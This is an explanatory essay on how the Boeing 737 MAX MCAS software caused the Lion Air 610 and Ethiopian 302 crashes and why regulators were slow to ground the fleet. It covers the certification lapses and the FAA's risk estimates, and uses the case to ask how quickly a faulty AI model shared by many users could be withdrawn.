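# How the Boeing 737 MAX MCAS failures were stopped after two crashes, and whether a faulty AI model could be withdrawn as fast

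## MCAS and the two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a design that was first certified in 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first MAX model on 8 March 2017, and it began carrying passengers two months later. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in farmland south-east of Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. In both accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software new to the 737, repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each aircraft indicated that the nose was too high.

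Every MAX in service carried the same software, so the whole fleet was at risk until regulators grounded it, more than four months after the first crash, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. A faulty AI model poses a similar problem, because thousands of organisations may be using the same model at once, all exposed to the same mistake. Investigators documented so many of the steps in the MAX case that it can help us judge whether a developer, or anyone else, could find such a mistake and withdraw the model as fast as regulators withdrew the aircraft. The comparison covers mistakes by AI systems, not systems that pursue goals of their own or resist shutdown.

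### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing sold the MAX on fuel economy, much of which came from new engines. These have wider fans than the engines of earlier 737s, and the 737 sits low on its landing gear, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the aircraft flies with its nose well up, the engine housings generate lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tends to raise the nose further. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the result as aerodynamic instability in critical situations.

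The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Past that point, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, lift collapses and the aircraft stalls. Pilots rely partly on feel to avoid a stall, since the control column should become heavier to pull as the aircraft nears one. On the MAX, extra lift from the engines made the pull lighter. MCAS restored the weight by trimming the nose down at high angles of attack, which made the aircraft handle like its predecessors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

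The 737 measures the angle with a small vane on each side of the forward fuselage. Each vane swings to line up with the airflow, like a weathervane, and electrical components inside the sensor measure how far it has turned.

### How MCAS moved the tail

A 737 pilot controls pitch in two ways. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. Pilots can also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that holds the elevators, using an electric motor that turns a long screw. They do this to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant effort on the column. If the stabilizer moves far towards nose-down, they have to pull hard on the column to fly level.

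MCAS worked through this trim motor. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes the mechanism. The software ran in two flight control computers, only one of which could drive the stabilizer at any time. The left computer did so on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer read only the vane on its own side, so MCAS depended on a single sensor on any flight. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were up, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.

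MCAS then tilted the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second for up to about ten seconds, or roughly 2.5 degrees. One degree is one unit on the cockpit trim scale, which runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, with neutral at about 4. Once the angle of attack fell again, the software returned the stabilizer to approximately its previous position. If the vane was stuck at a high reading, the software did not return the stabilizer.

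Pilots could immediately interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but using the switches also reset the software. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS issued a new nose-down command. The designers assumed that crews would trim back to neutral each time. If a pilot stopped short of neutral, the next cycle began with the aircraft trimmed further nose-down than at the start of the previous one.

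Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, a firm pull halted any nose-down trim, but Boeing suppressed that safeguard while MCAS was active because MCAS was designed to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling up. The lasting remedy was to move either of two switches behind the flap lever to CUTOUT, which removed power from the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a hand wheel that needs about 15 turns to move the stabilizer one degree.

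A faulty vane affected more than MCAS because its readings also fed the stall warning and the corrections that the aircraft applies to airspeed and altitude. One wrong reading could both set off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and make the captain's displayed airspeed and altitude differ from the first officer's. The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between its two vanes, but a software error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither of the crashed aircraft had. The pilots in October 2018 also did not know what was moving the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the flight manual and crew training contained nothing about MCAS.

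### The flight of 28 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft had shown speed and altitude faults since 26 October. On the 28th, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not reveal.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening, and its stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew saw warnings that the two airspeeds and the two altitudes disagreed, and a light for the system that gives the control column its artificial feel. When MCAS activated, the pilot noticed the automatic trim pushing the nose down, investigator Nurcahyo Utomo told reporters (The Jakarta Post, 2018). After the crew moved the stabilizer trim to cutout, the repeated nose-down movements stopped, and the aircraft landed in Jakarta.

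So a crew that had never heard of MCAS could stop it if someone realized that the moving trim called for the cutout switches. After landing, the crew reported some of the malfunctions but did not mention the stick shaker or that they had used the cutout switches. They also could not report that the vanes disagreed, because their aircraft did not display that alert, and KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for that alert would have fixed the fault. The engineers in Jakarta therefore worked from an incomplete list of symptoms, and the defective sensor stayed on the aircraft.

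### Lion Air 610

The next morning, two other pilots flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, with 187 other people on board. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's problems. FlightGlobal reports that KNKT believed the crew may not have known about the problems, which would have left them less able to anticipate them happening again.

The left and right vanes already differed by about 21 degrees on the take-off roll. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway at 6.20 a.m. Within seconds the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed (164 knots on the left, 173 on the right), and half a minute later that the altitudes did too. He asked whether the captain meant to return to the airport, but the captain did not answer. He then asked air traffic control how high the aircraft was. The controller's radar showed 900 feet,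 while the captain's display read 790 and the first officer's read 1,040. The captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. They told the controller that they had a flight control problem and asked for somewhere to hold.

Until this point the flaps had been out, so MCAS could not act. At 6.22 the crew retracted them, a normal step in any climb. As soon as the flaps were fully up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain asked for the flaps again, and five seconds of electric trim brought the stabilizer back to 4.7, still well short of 6.1. The aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet a minute and lost about 600 feet. Australian Aviation's account of the preliminary report, *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018), says the flaps were extended to 5,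 a setting at which MCAS could not operate. The crew had no way of knowing that this had stopped MCAS, and the cycle resumed when the flaps came up again.

It continued for most of the remaining flight. Fortune (2018) reported from the recorder data that the trim moved more than 30 times, while the pilots countered each nose-down movement and held the column back. In about the last 30 seconds they appear to have countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea at about 6.32. All 189 people on board died.

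The pilots had started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. They never identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer (trim that moves without a pilot's command), the diagnosis that leads to the cutout switches. KNKT attributed their difficulties to the number of alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and many distracting exchanges with air traffic control. MCAS's behaviour must also have made the diagnosis harder, because a stabilizer that stops whenever the pilot touches the trim switch and starts again five seconds later does not look much like a runaway.

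### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Its captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. Its first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Unlike the Lion Air crews, they had instructions for dealing with repeated nose-down trim, which Boeing and the FAA had issued the previous November and the airline had added to the flight manual.

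Shortly after lift-off, at 8.38 a.m. local time, the reading from the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right one never went above 15.3. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's displayed speed and altitude fell below the first officer's. The captain tried to engage the autopilot three times and succeeded on the third, at about 1,000 feet. It stayed engaged for 32 seconds, during which the captain ordered the flaps up. Four seconds after it disconnected, the flaps were fully retracted, which met the last condition for MCAS to activate.

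The stabilizer positions below come from the flight data that the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published.

| Local time | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38 | Take-off | 5.6 |
| 8:39:23 to 8:39:56 | Autopilot on, trimming nose-down | 4.6 |
| 8:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 8:40:14 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | Second MCAS command, about 7 seconds, which the captain stops by trimming up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
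| 8:40:38 | Crew moves the trim switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 8:43:11 | Switches back to normal; two very short trim-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 8:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer proposed the cutout twice, and the captain agreed, less than 40 seconds after MCAS first acted. The cutout worked, as shown by the fact that the stabilizer did not move at 8:40:43. But when they cut the power, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, half its value before MCAS intervened. From then on, the two men had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did.

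The aircraft's speed made this worse. The engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight. The automatic throttle could not reduce the thrust, because the flight management computer had detected a large difference between the left and right airspeeds and had stopped sending valid commands. The crew received no explicit alert about this. At 8:41:21 the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots and a continuous warning began. The pilots remarked on the speed several times, but the thrust stayed high. Half a minute after the warning began, the first officer tried the hand wheel and said that it was not working. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed rises, because the air load on the tail increases. Moving the stabilizer from 2.3 units back to 4.6 would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel, at 15 turns per unit.

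At 8:43 the captain said that pitching up together was not enough. The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches returning to normal, and the flight data confirm that someone had restored power to the electric trim. The crew could now use it to bring the stabilizer back, as they had at 8:40, when nine seconds of electric trim cancelled an entire MCAS command. For reasons that remain unclear, they made only two brief inputs this time. They also tried again to engage the autopilot, without success. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS acted for the fourth time. The nose fell from half a degree above the horizon to nearly eight degrees below it in three and a half seconds, and pulling back on the controls did not raise it. The recording ends at 8:43:44 with the aircraft diving at 500 knots. All 157 people on board died, less than four minutes after the first MCAS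 command.

### What the investigators concluded

KNKT published its final report in October 2019. It judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and, in a presentation to the victims' families, criticised the system's reliance on a single sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). But the nine contributing factors it listed also included maintenance and the conduct of the flight. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises KNKT's position as being that Boeing set the events in motion, but other things still had to go wrong for the disaster to happen.

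The Ethiopian investigators reported in December 2022 and focused much more narrowly on MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their finding that the probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. The investigators called the MCAS activation unrecoverable.

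The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States, had sent comments on the draft, but the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. On 27 December the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It complained mainly that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, meaning how the crew perceived the situation, divided the work and reacted. The following month the NTSB (2023) also objected to several of the findings. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, took a similar view. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies complained that the final report had ignored or suppressed information from the recorders.

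The objectors have a good case on the narrow point. The Ethiopian bureau's own account of the flight shows that nobody reduced the thrust and that the two trim inputs at the end were short. "Unrecoverable" is also hard to reconcile with the recovery by the crew of 28 October. But this does little to exonerate the design. The House committee's staff counted faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond among the causes of both crashes. Only one of the three crews coped. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the cutout switches, reached for them within 40 seconds and still lost the aircraft. A regulator that leaves such a fault in service is relying on every crew to do better than two of these three did.

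### Who is responsible for what

Boeing designs the aircraft, writes the manuals that pilots and engineers use, and must devise a fix if the design proves unsafe. The FAA certifies that the design meets the safety rules, although it delegates part of that work to Boeing's own employees. It can also issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to inspect, change or operate an aircraft in a stated way, and it can ground all aircraft of a type.

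The FAA's authority does not extend to aircraft registered abroad. Indonesia's Directorate General of Civil Aviation and the Ethiopian Civil Aviation Authority each accepted the FAA's certification of the MAX through its own process. Each supervises its country's airlines and can ground aircraft on its own register. In practice, such authorities rely heavily on the regulator of the country where the aircraft was designed, which has seen the engineering evidence. Airlines train the crews, maintain the aircraft and record defects, and they can stop flying a type without waiting for an order.

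Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the accident investigation, and other countries send accredited representatives. Australia sent one to the Lion Air investigation, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators can question witnesses, read the recorders and publish recommendations at any stage, but they cannot ground aircraft. After Lion Air 610 crashed, that decision was up to the regulators and the airlines.

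## Recognising a fault that every aircraft shares

After a crash, a regulator needs to know whether the cause was a defect in that one aircraft or in the design. A design defect remains a danger because every other aircraft built to that design has it too.

A common-mode fault is a single defect present in every copy of a system, so copies that engineers count as independent can fail in the same way. It undermines the usual protection in aviation, which is to duplicate important parts. Suppose each of two computers fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million. But if both run the same defective software, an input that makes one fail will also make the other fail, so the second computer adds almost no protection.

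A fault that every aircraft shares can stay harmless for years until a local event triggers it. On the MAX, the fault was that MCAS acted on one vane's reading without checking it against anything else, and the trigger was a vane that read too high. Investigators who find a broken part in the wreckage still have to choose between several explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Where the defect lies | Aircraft at risk | Remedy |
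|---|---|---|---|
| One-off defect | One aircraft, or one part on it | That aircraft | Repair it |
| Bad batch | Parts from one production run or repair shop | Aircraft carrying those parts | Trace and replace the parts |
| Chance cluster | Unrelated defects that happen to cause accidents close together | No particular group | Deal with each cause separately |
| Common-mode fault | The design or software of the type | Every aircraft of the type | Change the design |

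If the same trigger would cause the same failure in another aircraft of the same model, with a different crew and a different airline, the fault is in the design.

An MCAS failure has to mean that the software repeatedly trims the nose down on a false reading, because whether the aircraft then crashes also depends on the pilots. This happened on the flight of 28 October 2018, which landed safely in Jakarta, and again the next morning on the flight that crashed. Because it happened to both crews, there was early evidence that the pilots had not caused the problem. Someone who counted only crashes might have taken the safe landing as a sign that the aircraft was sound.

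### Two unrelated sensor faults

The vane that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air aircraft was second-hand. It came from an older 737 operated by Malindo Air, Lion Air's Malaysian sister company, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, rebuilt it in 2017. Xtra miscalibrated it during that work, the Los Angeles Times reported. The installation check in Denpasar could have revealed the error. A Lion Air mechanic gave investigators photographs as a record of the job, but they showed a different aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

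All this looked like a one-off defect or a bad batch. In October 2019 the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate after finding that the company had kept poor records for nearly ten years and could not show that it had adequate tools or trained staff for its repairs. If miscalibration had been the whole problem, airlines could have solved it by tracing every vane that Xtra had rebuilt.

The Ethiopian vane failed differently, and investigators still disagree about why. The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The dispute matters for assigning blame, and because a factory electrical fault might have affected other aircraft. It makes little difference to the diagnosis of MCAS, since both explanations are unrelated to the calibration error made in a Florida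 workshop. The Lion Air vane was wrong by 21 degrees and the Ethiopian vane by nearly 60, and in both cases the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Sensor faults like these had happened many times. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment had damaged angle-of-attack sensors on US aircraft. CNN found 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Most of those aircraft had no MCAS, so a faulty sensor was usually a nuisance, whereas on the MAX it could start a dive.

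Every MAX carried the same fault, but a crash also required an angle-of-attack vane to read too high on the side that MCAS was using for that flight. The failures therefore came one at a time, and each could be attributed to the particular airline, pilots and maintenance history. The term "common-mode" can mislead here because it can suggest that everything fails at once. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, can meet the same trigger thousands of times in a day.

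A good safety record was weak evidence that MCAS was safe. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before Lion Air 610 crashed, and Boeing had delivered about 250 MAXs by November 2018. On nearly all of their flights the angle-of-attack vanes worked, so those flights gave no information about what MCAS would do with a faulty one.

### How the safety assessment missed it

Boeing and the FAA therefore had to find the fault through analysis and in simulators, before the MAX entered service. Boeing had to judge how serious it would be if MCAS trimmed the nose down when it should not. Safety engineers grade such failures by severity, with "major" below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" at the top, and the grade determines how much protection the design needs. Creedy reports that Boeing's hazard assessment graded this failure as major, but raised it to hazardous for a steep test turn.

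The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under its guidance, the failure of a single component should never cause one. Boeing could not have justified relying on one angle-of-attack vane if it had graded an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, but the lower grades it chose did not require a second vane.

Those grades depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise unwanted MCAS commands as a runaway stabilizer and respond within four seconds, a figure based on FAA guidance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, looked for studies that supported the guidance and found none. The NTSB found that Boeing had never evaluated how crews would cope with all the other alerts that a bad vane sets off. Pilots were the only backup for a false reading, and most did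 not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker that the House committee compared with the MAX. The tanker's MCAS takes readings from at least two vanes, moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has limited power to lower the nose. Pilots can stop it by pulling back on the column.

### The 2012 simulator test

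Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption more than four years before the MAX was certified. On 1 November 2012, one of its engineers emailed colleagues about recent simulator sessions in which test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a tight turn at a high angle of attack. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome catastrophic because, as Boeing later recorded, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

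The engineer rightly asked whether Boeing could rely on training and knowledge of MCAS to make pilots react quickly enough, or should raise the grade to catastrophic on the assumption that some would react too slowly. Boeing kept the lower grade and later left MCAS out of the training.

The ten-second result appears in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to June 2018, the last written when airlines were already flying the MAX. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA prepared, approved or received these documents. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee's staff in 2020 that he learned of the result only while preparing for their interview. He also did not know when he approved the design that MCAS used one sensor or that it could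 activate repeatedly.

Boeing's case for relying on a single vane assumed that every crew would react quickly, and one slow pilot in a simulator is enough to refute that assumption. The simulator tests included too few pilots to show how often airline crews would be slow. The test pilots were also presumably expecting something to go wrong, unlike an airline crew just after take-off.

### More power without a fresh assessment

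MCAS was originally a weaker system. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the G-force (the extra load in a tight turn) and the angle of attack were high. A faulty angle-of-attack vane therefore could not have triggered it in an ordinary climb.

Then test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as the earlier design allowed. The version that airlines received no longer had the G-force condition, so one false reading could activate MCAS, which had previously required two separate signals.

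A change of this size called for a new assessment, but the international panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover the wider range. In December 2018 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests only on the earlier version. A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, arguing that it operated far outside normal flight. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

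In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trim inputs, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed. MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor, so it had no second reading to check a false one against.

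In the same email exchange, one engineer came close to describing the accidents. He wrote that he did not consider the problem a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might end up "in a large mistrim". Two days later, participants in a meeting decided that a false high reading required no redesign, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to it. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, but the formal certification records did not include the reasoning. When Indonesian investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator, two MCAS activations without any response from the pilot made the control column too heavy to move.

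Hindsight makes these emails seem more prescient than they were. The committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and an investigator who searches that many pages after two crashes will find the worries that came true. Boeing's engineers must have raised many others that came to nothing. But they could have tested repeated MCAS activation in a simulator in an afternoon, and they settled the question by discussion instead.

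### Why the FAA did not catch the error

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training, and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. Both accounts can be true, because regulators could have heard about MCAS without learning which facts about it mattered.

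In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the redesign, but other key staff did not understand when MCAS would activate or what several false activations on one flight could do. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff to deal with an organisation of 1,500 people inside Boeing who did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

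The FAA had originally planned to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

The alert for disagreeing vanes might have exposed a bad sensor in service, though it would not have stopped MCAS. It should have lit up when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and the Lion Air vanes differed by 20 degrees. But a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than one in five had. Boeing's supplier introduced the error in 2015 while fixing another problem, and Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing the effect. By the time of the first crash, the alert did not work on roughly 200 aircraft.

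Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. Boeing and the FAA have both said the alert was not critical to safety. That is defensible for a pilot in an emergency, who has more urgent things to look at, but not for the engineers who had to find the faulty vane.

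### What was known by 8 November 2018

Ten days after Lion Air 610 crashed, Boeing and the FAA had enough information to apply the test. On 6 November, Boeing sent operators a bulletin, covering all MAX aircraft, which warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down trim that the pilots had not commanded. The bulletin listed the alert for disagreeing vanes as a possible warning sign, but only on aircraft with the optional display. Boeing had by then told the FAA that the alert did not work on aircraft without it.

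The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive with a similar warning on 7 November. US regulations allow it to issue such a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. So nine days after the crash, the FAA had determined, in legal terms, that the problem was not confined to one aircraft.

The crew of 28 October had logged disagreements in speed and altitude, so two sets of pilots had trouble with the aircraft on consecutive days. Boeing already had on file the ten-second test result, the emails about faulty readings and the decision not to redesign. The evidence available before the second crash was enough to show that every MAX would respond to a bad vane in the same way.

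But no one group had put all of this together. Boeing, which had the design history, was defending the design. The FAA had the authority to act, but according to Gates, its engineers did not begin asking detailed questions about MCAS until a series of meetings in early January 2019.

### Why an FAA official called the crash a one-off

In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the two congressmen who led the House committee and its aviation subcommittee. The committee reports that he called the Lion Air crash a "one off" event and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

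Several things made that explanation easy to accept. The sensor had been badly repaired, the previous crew had saved the aircraft, and the aircraft's maintenance log left out the most useful facts. Lion Air also had a poor reputation. The European Union had banned the airline from its airspace from 2007 to 2016, and Lion Air aircraft had been in ten earlier accidents. The two pilots were experienced, however. One had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the other more than 4,200.

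Boeing's safety assessment encouraged the same conclusion. It judged the design safe on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly, so a crash in which they did not looked like a failure by the pilots. The FAA's review of MCAS did little to correct this. A draft dated 8 February found gaps in Boeing's information that would have prevented an independent reviewer from understanding how MCAS worked, but it found no breach of the rules. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it.

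Bahrami mistook the trigger, a bad vane, for the cause. He was right that another vane with that history was unlikely to turn up on another MAX, but the software that had turned the bad vane into a dive was on every aircraft in the fleet.

His view is consistent with the November directive only if the new instructions made every crew reliable. The shared fault would then have stopped mattering, and only the conduct of the Lion Air pilots would have needed explaining. The FAA's own risk estimate assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail, so the agency did not believe the instructions had made every crew reliable.

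## Estimating how many more crashes to expect

The assumption that 1 crew in 100 would fail comes from a risk analysis that the FAA completed on 3 December 2018, five weeks after Lion Air 610 crashed. The FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. Members of Congress later asked how the FAA could have left the aircraft flying with that estimate. It did so partly because the same inputs implied only about a 1% chance of a second crash within the next few months. Both results come from a short calculation with one badly wrong input.

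### How TARAM works

The FAA used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), its standard way of calculating the danger from a defect in aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, gives the basic formula:

Fleet risk = expected occurrences × probability of an unsafe outcome, given an occurrence × severity

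An engineer starts by choosing an event that could lead to an accident, such as the failure of a part. The engineer then estimates how many times it will occur by multiplying its frequency by the exposure, which is the total flying the affected aircraft will do. The next term is the chance that the event leads to an outcome such as a crash. Severity is either the number of people who die or the share of people on board who die.

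Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, for a total of 3 million hours. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, the engineer should expect 30 failures. If 1 failure in 10 causes a crash, there will be about three crashes. If each crash kills 150 people, the fleet risk is 450 deaths.

A design error is present on every flight, so it has no frequency of its own. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, in an undated draft revision of the 2011 edition, tells engineers to count another event in the chain instead. For MCAS, the obvious choice is an angle-of-attack vane that reads too high. The second term is then, in effect, the chance that the crew fails to stop the nose-down trim. The simplest version of the method suits vanes because they do not fail on a schedule. According to the National Academies, that version treats failures as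 random and assumes that a part is as likely to fail on a new aircraft as on an old one.

Engineers run the calculation over different periods because the FAA has several decisions to make. The guidelines in this table come from the draft handbook and may differ in places from those in force in 2018.

| Measure | What it covers | What the FAA uses it for | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime fleet risk | All remaining flying by the fleet, with no fix | Deciding whether the defect is a safety issue | 3 deaths |
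| 90-day fleet risk | The next 90 days | Ranking defects by urgency | None |
| Fleet risk while a fix is on its way | From the decision to require a fix until airlines have installed it | Deciding whether the fix will come soon enough | 3 deaths, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second fatal crash |
| Individual risk | One person's chance of death per flight hour | Catching defects that put few flights at risk, but badly | 1 in 10 million; urgent action to be considered above 1 in 1 million |

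For an aircraft carrying about 190 people, an expected three deaths means roughly a 1 in 60 chance of a crash that kills everyone on board.

The guidelines are not binding. Only the FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft type, and the handbook sets no level of risk at which that must happen. The National Academies panel thought it should stay that way, because a TARAM result was never meant to be the only basis for a decision.

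### The analysis of 3 December 2018

The House committee released the FAA's worksheet at a hearing on 11 December 2019. The FAA assumed that 4,800 MAXs would fly over the life of the programme, FlightGlobal reported. It estimated 15.4 fatal accidents and about 2,900 deaths, or 188 per accident, so it must have assumed nearly full aircraft and no survivors.

The FAA's estimate of 15.4 accidents assumed that the software was unchanged but that the directive issued in November was in force. In *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's printed record of the hearing, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, says the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. Without the directive, the estimate would presumably have been higher.

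Accounts of the assumed fleet life differ. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the result as one crash every two or three years, which would spread 15 crashes over 30 to 45 years. The draft handbook may explain both figures. It tells engineers to assume that an aircraft retires at 35 if they have no better information. With ten more years of production, the last retirement would be about 45 years away, although each aircraft would fly for a shorter time. The handbook also warns against multiplying the total number of aircraft by the total span of years, because that would count flying that never takes place. Since 4,800 appears to be the total number of aircraft, 30 years is the better match, and the calculations below use it except where they give a result for 45.

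DeFazio compared the 15 crashes with the FAA's standard for certifying new designs, which allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly about 430 million hours in its lifetime. A defect that just met the standard would cause less than half a crash in that time, so the FAA was expecting about 35 times as many crashes as the standard allows. The draft handbook says that engineers should not use TARAM to reopen a certification, but a result this far from the standard was a strong sign that Boeing had graded the hazard wrongly.

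An FAA analysis from between the two crashes also estimated the individual risk, but the published figures conflict. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* gives 2.68 deaths per 1 million flight hours and calls this more than twice the guideline of 1 per 10 million, but it would be almost 27 times the guideline. The article probably should have said 2.68 per 10 million, which fits "more than twice". Under the draft handbook, the FAA should consider urgent action when the risk is above 1 per million, and only the higher figure passes that threshold. Both figures are above the level that marks a safety issue.

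### The assumption about crews

If 1 crew in 100 fails to cope with an MCAS malfunction and the result is 15.4 crashes, the FAA must have expected about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet, or roughly one for every three aircraft Boeing would build. The crash estimate then depends entirely on how many crews cope. If 1 in 10 fails instead, the same malfunctions cause 154 crashes.

The FAA had little evidence for its estimate that 1 in 100 crews would fail to handle the malfunction. By 3 December, two crews had faced it and one had lost the aircraft. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would have been only about 2%. DeFazio similarly said at the hearing that crews had a 50% success rate after the first crash.

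The FAA could reasonably reply that neither Lion Air crew had the directive. Pilots who know what to look for should do better, but the directive would have had to make crews fifty times less likely to fail for the failure rate to drop from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100. If it made them five times less likely, which would be a good result for a written notice, the rate would be 1 in 10.

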